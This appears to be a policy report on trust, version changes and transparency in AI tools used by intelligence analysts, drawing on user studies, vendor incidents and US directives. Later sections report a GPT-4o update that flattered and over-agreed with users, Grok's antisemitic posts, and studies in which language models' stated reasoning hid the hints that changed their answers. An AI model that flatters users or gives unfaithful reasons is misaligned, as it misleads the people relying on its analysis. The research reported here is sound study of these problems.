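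Suppose version 1 of a tool got 800 of 1,000 judgements right, and an analyst knew exactly where it failed. The analyst checked those 200 cases by hand and always found the right answer, so all 1,000 final judgements were right. An update then raises the tool's total to 850 by fixing 130 of the old errors and introducing 80 new ones among the other 800 cases. The analyst still checks the same 200 cases and accepts the other 800 unread, so the new errors go uncorrected and only 920 final judgements are right.

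An analyst who had never checked anything would have gained 50 right answers from the same update. Most people are somewhere in between. If an analyst's habits caught a share *k* of version 1's errors, spread evenly over the 200, the analyst made 800 + 200*k* right judgements before the update and 850 + 70*k* after it. The change is 50 − 130*k*, so on these numbers the update hurts analysts who caught more than about 38 per cent of the old errors and helps those who caught fewer.

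The harm from the 80 errors also depends on how they are distributed. If they all involve intercepts in one dialect, a one-sentence warning would let the analyst adjust at once. If they follow no pattern, the agency can only warn analysts to check all of the tool's output more closely for a while. The compatibility score is 90 per cent in both cases, so an agency would need to see the new errors as well as the score.

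### How trust follows a change in reliability

The calculation assumes that the analyst keeps the old habits after the update. Research on how trust changes over time suggests that people tend to keep them, at least for a while. In a 1992 experiment, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant whose equipment developed faults. In their model of the results, an operator's trust depended partly on their previous trust, as well as on the plant's performance and faults.

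Marusich, Files and colleagues describe similar, more recent findings in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the US Army's research laboratory. People's trust in a system at one moment strongly predicts their trust in it at the next. Failures change their trust more than successes do. As they gain experience with a system of constant reliability, each new result changes their trust less. The researchers conclude that changes in trust can lag substantially behind changes in the system.

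Most of the studies behind these findings kept the tool's reliability constant and watched how people reacted to single successes and failures, as Marusich and colleagues acknowledge. The claim that trust lags after a real change is therefore partly an inference. Users can also react only to the failures they see, and because failures weigh so heavily on trust, an analyst who sees a conspicuous error may drop a tool too quickly.

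Slow adjustment can be rational. Suppose an analyst judges a tool by its whole record, which is 190 right answers in 200 checked cases, or 95 per cent. An update then lowers its accuracy to 75 per cent. After another 200 checks, the analyst will have seen about 340 right answers in 400 and will put the tool's accuracy at 85 per cent, still ten points too high. Averaging over the whole record is the best method if the tool stays the same, and it fails here only because the first 200 cases came from the version before the update.

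The analyst could instead look only at the last 20 checked cases and become suspicious if the tool got three or more wrong. If the tool's accuracy had fallen to 75 per cent, this would happen about 91 times in 100. But it would also happen about one time in 13 if the tool were unchanged at 95 per cent, and 20 checks might take weeks. Knowing the date of the update helps more than either method, because the analyst can start counting afresh from that day.

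There is some evidence that telling people about a tool's reliability changes what they do. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study of an aid for identifying friend or foe in combat, in which participants who knew how reliable the aid was relied on it more than those who didn't. Marusich and colleagues cite experiments in which showing people a cue when they were relying on a system too much or too little reduced the lag. Neither result comes from intelligence analysis. The second is more useful here because the cue appeared when the person's behaviour showed a need for it.

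### What vendors have changed, and how it came to light

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI, automated tests and a small user trial had given good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured excessive agreement. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. An analyst who asked the model during those days whether the evidence supported a favoured hypothesis would have been more likely to be told that it did.

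Answers can also get worse without a new model. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults in the systems that run Claude, which had overlapped in August and early September. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for a different kind of request. It first affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model, but after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16 per cent in the worst hour. Users who had one request misrouted were likely to have later ones misrouted too, so one person could repeatedly get worse answers while a colleague noticed nothing. The company's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

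Other cases from 2025 involved a change of instructions and the replacement of a model. In July, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI blamed the code around the model rather than the model itself, saying an update had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. In August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o as an option in ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after they objected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a fault in the component that decides which model answers a question had made answers worse on launch day.

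In the litigation over Claude, the Washington court gave weight to the vendor's control over future versions, as well as to the refusals at the public health agency, which Anthropic then worked to resolve. The Pentagon had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it sufficient that the company trains the model and could in theory push updates to it. The law firm criticizes the ruling, and the California court found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. But the Washington court's reasoning applies to every outside supplier, even an honest one, because whoever trains the next version decides how it will behave.

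These incidents became public because they were embarrassing or expensive, so they can't show how often vendors change their tools or how often a change does harm. They show that a vendor's tests can miss a change that users notice. ChatGPT has many users, and many of them can tell immediately when an answer is bad. A tool on a classified network has far fewer users, and their complaints may take longer to reach someone who can recognize that they are related.

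### Why a changing tool needs a different transparency

Most proposals for transparency describe a tool at one moment, by documenting its training data and test scores or explaining a single output. For a tool that changes, an analyst also needs to know whether the description still applies. The argument runs as follows:

1. An analyst's trust in a tool rests on evidence about one version of it, working on material of a certain kind.
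2. The next version may fail on different cases, and so may the same version on different material.
3. The outputs seldom reveal the change.
4. The outcomes that would reveal it come too late, or never.
5. Therefore an analyst who has done everything right can still be relying on evidence that has expired, unless someone discloses the change or tests the tool again.

A long run of harmless updates gives an analyst some reason to trust how a company makes updates, and so to expect that the next version will be good. Lee and See's account of trust allows for this, and a defender of vendors could use it to dispute the first premise. But the analyst still wouldn't know which intercepts the next version will misread, and analysts use that knowledge to decide what to check. The general expectation can also be wrong, as it was with the GPT-4o update, which came from a company with plenty of practice.

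The second premise is only that an update may change which cases a tool gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues showed that this often happens when developers retrain for accuracy alone, but their models were small classifiers. Nobody has published compatibility scores for the tools that intelligence agencies use.

The third premise has exceptions. Anyone will notice Thai characters in an English summary or a sudden refusal. These changes are less dangerous because people stop and ask about them. But a summary that leaves out a contrary report reads as smoothly as one that includes it. Even an analyst who notices something odd can easily attribute it to normal variation, since the same version can give different answers on different days. A few checks by hand may not reveal the change. In the constructed example, 10 per cent of the outputs that the analyst had learned to accept unread are wrong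 after the update, so an analyst who spot-checks five of them has a 59 per cent chance of finding no errors.

If a vendor updates a tool every month and the outcome of a judgement becomes known after a year, the analyst will by then be using a version twelve updates later than the one that helped with the judgement. The outcome is still useful for learning about the analysis, but it is poor evidence about the current version of the tool.

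The conclusion recommends disclosure or testing because disclosure alone would miss some changes. Vendors can announce updates and administrators can announce new instructions, but nobody will announce drift or an adversary's deception. To detect these, the agency has to keep testing the tool on recent material for which a person has independently established the answers. Such testing works better against drift than against an adversary, who may hold back the deception until an important case.

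Analysts may not need notice of an update that introduces no new errors, since the only harm to them from not knowing would be some needless checks. But a version is usually called "better" because its average accuracy is higher, and in the example above the average rose while a careful analyst's results got worse. To decide whether a notice is needed, the people responsible would have to know the compatibility for each kind of work, which they can find out only by testing both versions on the same cases. Once they have done that, they may as well pass on the result. Not knowing about an update can also affect the reader of the intelligence. As in the earlier example of the missile tests, the analyst may give that reader the wrong reason for a changed judgement, even if the new version is right and the old one was wrong.

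The objection that people would ignore constant notices is stronger. An agency that counted every new instruction and every adjustment to the document store might record 60 changes a year to a conversational tool. If three affected a given analyst's work, 95 per cent of the notices would be irrelevant to that analyst, who would soon stop reading them. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms lead people to neglect automation, and there is no reason to expect people to pay more attention to notices about it.

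This is a reason to interrupt people rarely, but an agency should still record the changes. It can record all 60 and send the analyst only the three that matter, provided that someone has worked out which three those are. That selection can go wrong. OpenAI, for example, did not announce its April 2025 update because it expected the effect to be subtle. A complete record limits the damage, because an analyst who finds an answer strange can look up what changed that week. For the few changes that warrant an interruption, the experiments with cues suggest showing the warning when the analyst is about to accept an affected output. A message sent on the day of the update may be a month old by then.

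## What transparency does for the analyst

An analyst who learns that a summariser changed last week has a reason to be careful, but needs information about the particular output to decide which sentences to doubt. The information a tool provides can help the analyst find errors, but some of it only makes the tool easier to believe.

### Five things a tool can disclose

Suppose a conversational tool answers that a brigade's move to the disputed border is probably an exercise. The tool could disclose five things about that answer.

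| Disclosure | Example | What the analyst might find |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Links to four reports and the passages used | The tool misread a report or counted one informant twice |
| Uncertainty | A figure of 70 per cent, or a warning that the case is unlike the test data | No particular error, but a reason to check this answer before others |
| Reasoning | The brigade made the same move in two earlier autumns, and no field hospitals have appeared | A weak step, such as treating a lack of reports about hospitals as a lack of hospitals |
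| Limits | The tool searched only English-language reports | Relevant reports that the search could not have found |
| State of the system | The model version, the standing instructions and the date of the document store | The store is older than the brigade's move |

A tool can disclose any of these without the others. For example, an answer can cite four genuine reports even if the search behind it skipped everything in the local language. Calling a tool transparent therefore means little unless you specify what it discloses.

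### Explanation, visibility and context

Research on explainable AI has concentrated on reasoning, usually by showing which input features most influenced a model's output. A British group including Sam Hepenstal, of the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and the academic William Wong thought intelligence analysts needed more than this. Hepenstal, Kodagoda and colleagues proposed a framework for defence intelligence in *Algorithmic transparency of conversational agents* (2019). Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues then used it to build a tool for police work, described in *Developing conversational agents for use in criminal investigations* (2021).

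The framework separates explanation from visibility. Explanation lets users account for a result by showing the data and features behind it. Visibility lets them inspect the software's goals and constraints. Users interpret both in context, including their task and their existing idea of how the tool works.

For example, an analyst asks whether two people are linked, and the tool replies that it found no link. The tool may have searched the right records and reported the result correctly. But if it looked only for direct links and the analyst assumes that it also checked mutual acquaintances, the analyst will draw a false conclusion from a correct answer. A line stating that the search covered only direct links would reveal the misunderstanding where showing the records would not, provided that the analyst knows what "direct" means in this database.

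Interviews with four experienced analysts supported a similar conclusion. In *What are you thinking?*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed them scripted answers from an imaginary tool, half of which came with a description of the search. The analysts wanted to know which methods the tool had applied, which questions it could not answer and what it had left out. One worried that information was missing because of the search criteria.

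Each scripted answer also carried a confidence score of 0.92. The score measured how well the software had matched the question to a type it recognised, but the analysts found it confusing because they thought it was about the data. The group left the score out of its prototype.

### Pan, a tool that describes its own searches

The prototype, called Pan, answers questions about people, phones, vehicles and events in a database of the links between them. It predates the current use of large language models and works quite differently. If an analyst asks which vehicles James White owns, Pan does the following:

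1. It picks out "vehicles" and "James White" as the things to look for.
2. It replaces them with placeholders, and a classifier matches the remaining pattern to one of ten types of request.
3. It runs the small programs that belong to that type. They handle the search terms, the form of answer wanted, the pattern expected in the data and the search itself.
4. It returns a short answer, with a network graph of the records behind it.

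The researchers derived 658 training questions from interviews with four other analysts, and the classifier correctly matched more than 99 per cent of the test questions. They took the division of labour in step 3 from the psychologist Gary Klein's model of how experienced people recognise a situation and decide what to do.

Clicking on a lightbulb icon opens a description of each program that Pan ran, including its constraints. For example, an analyst who asks for "connections" can see that Pan searches for the shortest path between two entities and stops after three steps. Because each description belongs to a particular piece of code, it reliably matches what the software did.

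Pan is also adaptive. When an analyst marks an answer as suitable, Pan retrains on that question, so the same question might trigger a different search another day. The researchers argued that this made visibility more important, since the analyst could at least see which search had run each time.

### Ten analysts and a mobile phone

Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023), in *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, tested whether the descriptions helped. They recruited ten analysts from the police, the National Crime Agency, the military and the prison service, all with at least three years' experience in roles involving network analysis. All ten could see Pan's answers and the graph of the data, and five could also see the descriptions of its searches.

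The analysts had to work out who owned a mobile phone that had been used to text "I'll buy the gun" to a criminal with links to an organised crime group. They could not confirm the owner from the database, but a man named Paul Richards was the most likely one because he was connected to both the phone and the group. The analysts worked by video call and told a researcher what to ask Pan.

The researchers transcribed what the analysts said and coded each remark as showing understanding or misunderstanding of the tool or the case. They then compared how often each kind of remark occurred per ten minutes. The *p*-values below give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in the predicted direction, if the descriptions had no effect.

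| Measure | Analysts with descriptions | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks showing understanding of the tool | More | 0.042 |
| Remarks showing misunderstanding of the tool | Fewer | 0.005 |
| Gaps of over three minutes between questions | Fewer | 0.009 |
| Remarks showing understanding of the case | No significant difference | 0.485 |
| Remarks showing misunderstanding of the case | No significant difference | 0.364 |

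Analysts with the descriptions asked roughly as many questions as those without them but finished sooner. One of them first assumed that if Pan found no path between two entities, none existed. Ten seconds later, after reading the description, the analyst said that Pan was "only looking for three" and changed the line of questioning. All five analysts without the descriptions misunderstood the searches in some way. One assumed that asking for connections would return every indirect link, and so discounted a key suspect.

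These examples are the best evidence in the study, because they show a person catching a specific mistake, or failing to catch one, for a visible reason. The statistics are weaker, because five tests on ten people are fairly likely to produce a chance finding. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by five to allow for this leaves only the results for misunderstandings and long gaps significant. People who have just read how a search works will also naturally describe it more accurately.

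The study did not show that the descriptions led to better conclusions. All ten analysts reached a plausible hypothesis, and there was no correct answer to score them against. Hepenstal and colleagues tested Pan partly because other researchers had worried that transparency would overload people. The analysts were not overloaded, but Hepenstal and colleagues had limited Pan to ten functions to prevent this.

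### Turning the analytic standards into a scorecard

Pan's descriptions suit one small tool, but an agency buying software has to compare many. In 2019 a team supported by ODNI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST). It turns the nine tradecraft standards of ICD 203 into nine questions about a tool, and users rate the tool on each.

Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) carried out the main validation in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*. They built two versions of each of two tools, a richer one that should score well on MAST and a plain one that should score badly. READIT grouped and summarised news articles for intelligence analysts. Facewise compared the photograph on an identity document with one supposedly taken at an airport.

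The study recruited 177 people. After exclusions and withdrawals, the analysis covered 146 airport security officers who used Facewise and 23 DHS intelligence analysts who used READIT. Each participant used one version of the tool, then rated it from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on nine questions, for a total between 9 and 36. The table gives the analysts' average ratings of READIT.

| Criterion | What it asks about the tool | Richer version | Plain version |
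|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | How well it identifies sources and methods | 3.27 | 2.50 |
| Uncertainty | How well it indicates and explains uncertainty | 2.91 | 2.42 |
| Distinguishing | How well it separates results from underlying data | 3.27 | 2.25 |
| Alternatives | How well it identifies other plausible results | 2.91 | 1.25 |
| Relevance | How well it provides information and insight to users | 3.18 | 3.17 |
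| Logic | How well it helps users see how it derived its results | 3.18 | 2.25 |
| Change | How well it helps users compare results with earlier analysis | 2.82 | 1.75 |
| Accuracy | How accurate its judgements are, given the information available | 3.18 | 1.92 |
| Visualisation | How well it uses visual information | 3.09 | 2.42 |
| Total | | 27.8 | 19.9 |

The differences for uncertainty, relevance and visualisation were not statistically significant. To convey uncertainty, the richer version gave scores for how closely a word fitted a group of articles and how similar two groups were. An analyst could not tell from either score how likely a summary was to be wrong, so the small difference for uncertainty is understandable.

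The criterion for change follows standard 7 of ICD 203, so it concerns changes in analysis rather than in software. The richer version of READIT met the criterion by showing similar searches from other agencies, and that of Facewise did so by reporting how often the system had been uncertain about the officer's decisions. Neither feature would reveal that the developer had replaced the model, so a tool could score 4 for change the day after an unannounced update.

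The scorecard can also guide design. *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a team sets target MAST ratings, thinks of features to reach them, and tests prototypes with users. This gives developers a more concrete target than a general instruction to be trustworthy, but it also encourages them to add features that raise the rating, whether or not those features help anyone catch an error.

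### Better ratings without better work

The analysts used READIT to find a terrorist threat in news from an invented city called Vastopolis and to write a 250-word report about it. Researchers had planted misleading articles in the news, and they scored the reports from 1 to 5. Reports averaged 2.82 with the richer version of READIT and 3.33 with the plain version.

This doesn't show that the extra information did harm. With so few analysts and such varied scores, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about two points to a gain of about one. The scoring was also uncertain, since the two researchers agreed on only 74 per cent of the reports and used the lower score when they differed. The richer version was well ahead on the scorecard, but the scorecard didn't reflect this uncertainty about the quality of the work.

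The richer version may have misled people by displaying topics as bubbles whose size showed how often each topic appeared. In pilot tests, non-experts thought larger bubbles meant more important topics, which is a bad mistake when looking for a threat that few articles mention. Salehi and colleagues explained the bubbles in the training video but did not check whether the analysts had understood.

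The larger Facewise test produced a similar result. Officers with the richer version judged 77 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with 75 per cent for the other officers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with the richer version spent longer on each response, 13.3 seconds compared with 11.3. They also trusted the tool more, scoring 4.62 points on a standard questionnaire compared with 4.18.

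Higher trust would mean better calibration only if the officers with the plain version had trusted the tool too little. The study did not compare trust with performance, so it can't show whether they had. The face-matching algorithm had been right 95 per cent of the time on data from its development but only about 56 per cent of the time on difficult photographs, many of them of siblings. Well-calibrated officers would trust it much less on those photographs, but the officers rated their trust only once, at the end, so their ratings can't show whether they did.

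Officers rated the richer version of Facewise 2.82 for accuracy and the plain one 2.42, although both used the same face-matching algorithm. The richer version also checked for expired and altered documents, but its main accuracy-related feature was information about its own confidence and past performance.

Salehi and colleagues also found that MAST totals correlated positively with trust ratings, most strongly among the analysts. They took this as evidence that the scorecard is valid, and it suggests that MAST captures how trustworthy a tool seems. But the same people filled in both questionnaires in one sitting, so anyone who liked the tool would tend to score it highly on both. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether a high score reflects real trustworthiness.

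### When explanations raise over-reliance

Cohen and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made a system seem more trustworthy without improving people's decisions much. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

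How explanations affect results depends on how good the tool is. In a hypothetical example, explanations raise a person's acceptance of the tool's right answers from 80 to 90 per cent and of its wrong answers from 50 to 65 per cent. The questions are yes-or-no, so a person who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one.

| Tool's accuracy | Correct decisions per 100 without explanations | Correct decisions per 100 with explanations |
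|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64 + 10 = 74 | 72 + 7 = 79 |
| 50% | 40 + 25 = 65 | 45 + 17.5 = 62.5 |

The explanations improve results with the better tool, even though they increase over-reliance, because the person had been rejecting too many right answers. They make results worse when the tool is less accurate. An agency might therefore test explanations on an accurate version and correctly conclude that they help. If drift then made the tool less accurate, the same explanations could start to do harm, even though they read just as well as before.

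Some explanations reduce over-reliance. In maze experiments published in 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how hard the task was and how much effort it took to check the AI's answer using the explanation. When the task was hard and the explanation made checking easy, people accepted fewer wrong answers. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves or accepting the answer. A highlighted passage in an intercept is easy to check, so it may reduce over-reliance in the same way. Three paragraphs on why a foreign leader probably wants to avoid war add to the analyst's reading, and the analyst has nothing to check them against.

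### Confidence displays and judging first

A confidence display can be useful if the confidence it shows falls when the tool is likely to be wrong. McGuirl and Sarter tested one with 30 pilots in a flight simulator in 2006. An aid advised all the pilots on ice building up on the aircraft, and half of them also saw continually updated information on the aid's confidence. Those pilots had fewer stalls caused by ice than the others and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working.

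Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that showing a model's confidence on each case helped people match their trust to that confidence, but this alone did not make their decisions more accurate. They suggested that the person also needs information that the model lacks. An analyst with no other source on the subject learns from a low confidence figure only that the tool's answer is uncertain.

The figure can also be wrong. Facewise calculates its confidence by comparing the difference it measures between two faces with a threshold fixed in training. The calculation doesn't account for how unusual the photographs are, so two siblings whose faces measure as similar can produce a confident match.

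Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the tool's. Both versions of Facewise did this because the team had previously found that it improved accuracy. The validation had no comparison group without this step, so it doesn't show whether the step helped.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including having them decide first or wait for the advice. These reduced over-reliance compared with only showing an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An agency that chose tools by user satisfaction could therefore reject the designs that best reduce over-reliance.

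Deciding before seeing the AI's output also has a drawback. In 2022 Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional finding first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to make people defend it. For an analyst, deciding first makes most sense when accepting a wrong output would do far more harm than rejecting a right one.

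Making a judgement before seeing the tool's output is also impractical for some tools. An analyst can estimate the chance of a missile test before asking for the tool's estimate, but summarising sixty reports first would mean doing the work the summariser was meant to save.

### Whether a language model's reasons are its real ones

Pan's descriptions match its searches because people wrote both the code and the descriptions. Nobody wrote out the steps a language model takes to reach an answer. If an analyst asks for its reasons, the model generates them as more text, and they may be plausible but have played no part in producing the answer. Researchers call stated reasons faithful if they reflect what produced the answer.

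In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but these steps often omit something that influenced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. In cases where a hint changed the model's answer, the written steps mentioned it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Steps that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so an analyst cannot rely on length to judge whether the steps disclose what influenced the answer.

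An analyst could easily give such a hint by accident. Suppose the question about the brigade includes a note that the head of section suspects an exercise. The tool answers that it is an exercise, and cites two earlier autumns and the missing field hospitals. Both facts may be true and relevant, but the tool may have given that answer because of the note.

Other research is more encouraging. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that written steps are more informative when a model needs them to solve a problem than when it could answer without them. On tasks that required the steps, the models they tested had difficulty hiding what they were doing. By that argument, an analyst can learn more from the written steps of a long calculation about fuel supplies than from the reasons given for a one-word judgement about intentions. Newer models have since replaced the ones used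 in these experiments, and the percentages may now be higher or lower. Some services also show users only a summary of the steps, which may omit the revealing part.

The analyst can test a stated reason by changing the evidence. If the tool's main stated reason for answering "exercise" is the missing field hospitals, the analyst can remove the reports that bear on hospitals and ask again. Because answers vary, this takes several runs with the reports and several without. If "exercise" comes up about as often without the reports, they probably weren't decisive.

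Stated confidence needs the same caution, since Rabanser and colleagues found that it can match the average success rate without separating right answers from wrong ones. In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

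Sources had a more useful effect in an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, also from 2025, in which 308 people answered questions with help from a language model. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions are not something to design for, but they gave people a visible reason to doubt the answer.

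### Telling useful disclosures from reassuring ones

A disclosure helps an analyst find errors if it tends to look different when the output is wrong. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and shows a warning on 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. An analyst with time to check 20 answers can check the ones with warnings and catch 12 errors. Checking 20 at random would catch about 4. If every answer came with an equally fluent explanation instead, the analyst could read all 100 explanations and have no better idea which answers are wrong, and might feel more confident in all of them.

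Some information helps the analyst even though it is the same for every output. An analyst who knows that Pan is limited to three steps can tell whether a question might need a longer path. A statement that the developers trained a tool on varied, high-quality data doesn't help in this way, because the analyst can't connect it to the case at hand. It may be a good reason to buy the tool, and it will probably raise a trust rating.

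By this test, a tool's limits and checkable sources are the most useful disclosures. They complement each other, since analysts can use sources to catch false claims and limits to spot possible omissions. There is a clear reason for both to help, because they show the analyst where to look. But the evidence for limits comes mainly from the ten analysts who used Pan, and that for sources from members of the public, so neither result is well established for intelligence work.

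Showing the tool's confidence is useful if the agency has checked that confidence is lower in the cases the tool gets wrong, and has repeated the check after each update. Without that check, a figure of 92 per cent mainly reassures the analyst. Showing the tool's reasoning helps when each step refers to something the analyst can verify, such as a date, a calculation or a passage. If the reasoning is only a general account of why the answer is right, it is the disclosure most likely to make analysts accept more answers, whether right or wrong.

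None of these experiments tested whether showing analysts the state of the system helps them. Pan could learn from its users, but the researchers left out the feature that let analysts add new types of request. The MAST criteria do not include a version number. Analysts who knew the version could tell whether earlier experience and checks still apply, but not which answer is wrong.

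## Recording versions and updates

A version number helps an analyst only if someone has recorded what that version does differently from the previous one. American rules on AI in intelligence require registers, audits, tests and notices of change, but neither the law nor the main directive requires anyone to tell an analyst which version of a tool produced an output.

### The 2020 ethics framework

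ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), a guide for staff who buy, build or use AI, deals with versions more directly than the other texts but is also the least binding. In its section on "builds, versions, and evolutions", ODNI asks whether an auditor, or a consumer of the tool's outputs, will be able to tell "which version was in use at any given moment in time". It also asks which version drew on which data and produced which outputs, whether the team has allowed for drift, and whether users can see the documentation. If the team had kept such records and let users see them, the analyst in the earlier missile-test example could have looked up the May update before telling readers that new information had changed the estimate.

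ODNI describes the framework as "not a checklist" and accepts that parts of it may not apply everywhere, so an agency that answers "no" to the question about versions has broken no rule. Two later texts give the framework more weight. Congress requires the director of national intelligence to keep AI policies consistent with it, and the main directive on AI requires each agency's privacy and civil liberties safeguards to include adhering to guidance like it. But it's unclear what adhering to a list of questions involves, and neither text singles out the question about versions.

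### Intelligence Community Directive 505

The Director of National Intelligence gives the intelligence agencies policy and direction mainly through directives, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*. The directive on AI is ICD 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Avril Haines signed on 17 January 2025. Its requirements are mandatory, and five of them concern tools that change over time.

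| Duty | What it covers | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Every AI model that an agency uses, in a central registry | Staff across the agencies, except for exempt entries |
| Audit | Performance and compliance, periodically | The agency's own staff |
| Test | Unexpected shifts in performance, continuously or at intervals the agency chooses | Not specified |
| Give notice | Changes that could seriously harm another agency's work or degrade a function performed for the whole community | The community's chief AI officer, who may tell the other agencies' AI chiefs |
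| Label | Data that AI produced or substantially influenced | Whoever receives the data, unless secrecy or security prevents it |

ICD 505 does not mention version numbers. The chief AI officer decides what a registry entry contains, so an entry could include a full version history or little more than a name. The label shows that AI was involved but not which AI was used.

The directive's closest thing to a rule about updates is its duty to give notice. Agencies must report expected changes to software, hardware or data at least 30 days ahead, and unexpected ones as soon as practicable. But an update that makes one team's ranker miss a certain kind of report probably wouldn't harm another agency enough to require notice. Even if it did, the notice would go to senior officials, and the directive doesn't require them to pass it on to the analysts using the tool.

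Most of the directive doesn't apply to free public tools that an agency uses unmodified and under the same terms as the public. Vendors can change these tools overnight more easily than any others.

A later technical amendment brought ICD 505 into line with President Trump's January 2025 orders against diversity programmes, which don't concern versions. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 matters more because, according to Edwards (2026) in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, it replaced the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and associated guidance. ICD 505 bases its impact assessments and risk management framework on that earlier memorandum, so those parts now refer to a policy that has been replaced. The five duties in the table don't cite it and presumably still stand. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and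 Leaves Unresolved* places the new memorandum within a wider agenda of speeding up AI and rolling back oversight requirements.

The new memorandum nevertheless has a stricter rule on changes than the directive. Gokmen (2026) reports in *Trump signs 'historic directive' on AI in National Security Enterprise* that agencies must stop any company or other body from changing, weakening or disabling an AI system that American forces rely on unless officials have approved it first. Officials can't approve a change they don't know about, so the rule should end silent vendor updates to those systems. It's less clear whether the rule, which is about systems for "warfighters", covers a summariser used by an intelligence analyst.

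### The law behind the directive

Congress first passed a law on the Director of National Intelligence's AI policies in 2022 and expanded it in 2023 and 2025. The current text (50 U.S.C. 3334m, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*) mainly requires the director to write policies and review them every year. The policies must set conditions for continuously monitoring models and for retraining or retiring them. They must also set minimum documentation requirements for tools bought from outside.

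The policies must also include guidelines for tracking how retraining or retiring a model affects other systems. Suppose a ranker chooses which reports a summariser condenses. Retraining the ranker will change the summaries, even though the summariser and its version number stay the same. A record that covers only the summariser would not show why the summaries changed.

In December 2025 Congress extended the policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models hosted in classified environments. It also told the chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk, with benchmarks for common uses, including machine translation, object detection and object recognition. Congress didn't name summarising reports or drafting judgements, though the wording allows them to be added. Each agency head must now track and evaluate how well the agency's AI performs. As with ICD 505, an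 agency could comply with all of this without telling an analyst that a tool had changed.

### Foundation models and citations

Developers train foundation models, such as the large language models behind conversational tools, on broad data for many uses. ODNI issued interim guidance on these models in November 2024. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) describes the guidance as the first attempt to apply Executive Order 12333, the basic order governing American intelligence activities, to foundation models. The order's implementing rules assume that information is held in databases, whereas a model stores patterns from its training data.

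The *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024, AGORA copy) is mostly about privacy and has no rule on versions. It says agencies should explore ways to mark information about Americans that a model returns, so that someone can trace it to "the model and activity" that generated it. This doesn't require agencies to mark anything, and "the model" could mean a product name rather than a specific version. The guidance also distinguishes modifying a model, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its output), from augmenting it, which connects it to new data or tools without changing the weights. Both can change an answer, so a version record should cover both.

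Citation rules affect analysts more directly. Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, dated 2 December 2024, explains how to cite public and commercial information and open-source intelligence. Federal News Network reports that it covers classification models and generative AI and replaced a 2017 standard that was not public.

Commentators differ on what the standard requires about versions. Zubic's *ICS 206–01* gives analysts a checklist that includes the "model version and relevant parameters". Pangea Research argues that readers need these details because the same platform can give different results with different settings. But the standard's own example for generative AI, as reproduced in Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, gives only the platform and the prompt, so an analyst who followed it would leave out the version.

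It is also unclear whether agencies must follow the standard. Babel Street, a software vendor, says every agency must implement it. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Jason Barrett, the ODNI executive responsible for open-source intelligence, called it a foundational document and added, "It's guidance." Its parent directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, provides for new standards for types of sources that don't fit the usual citation.

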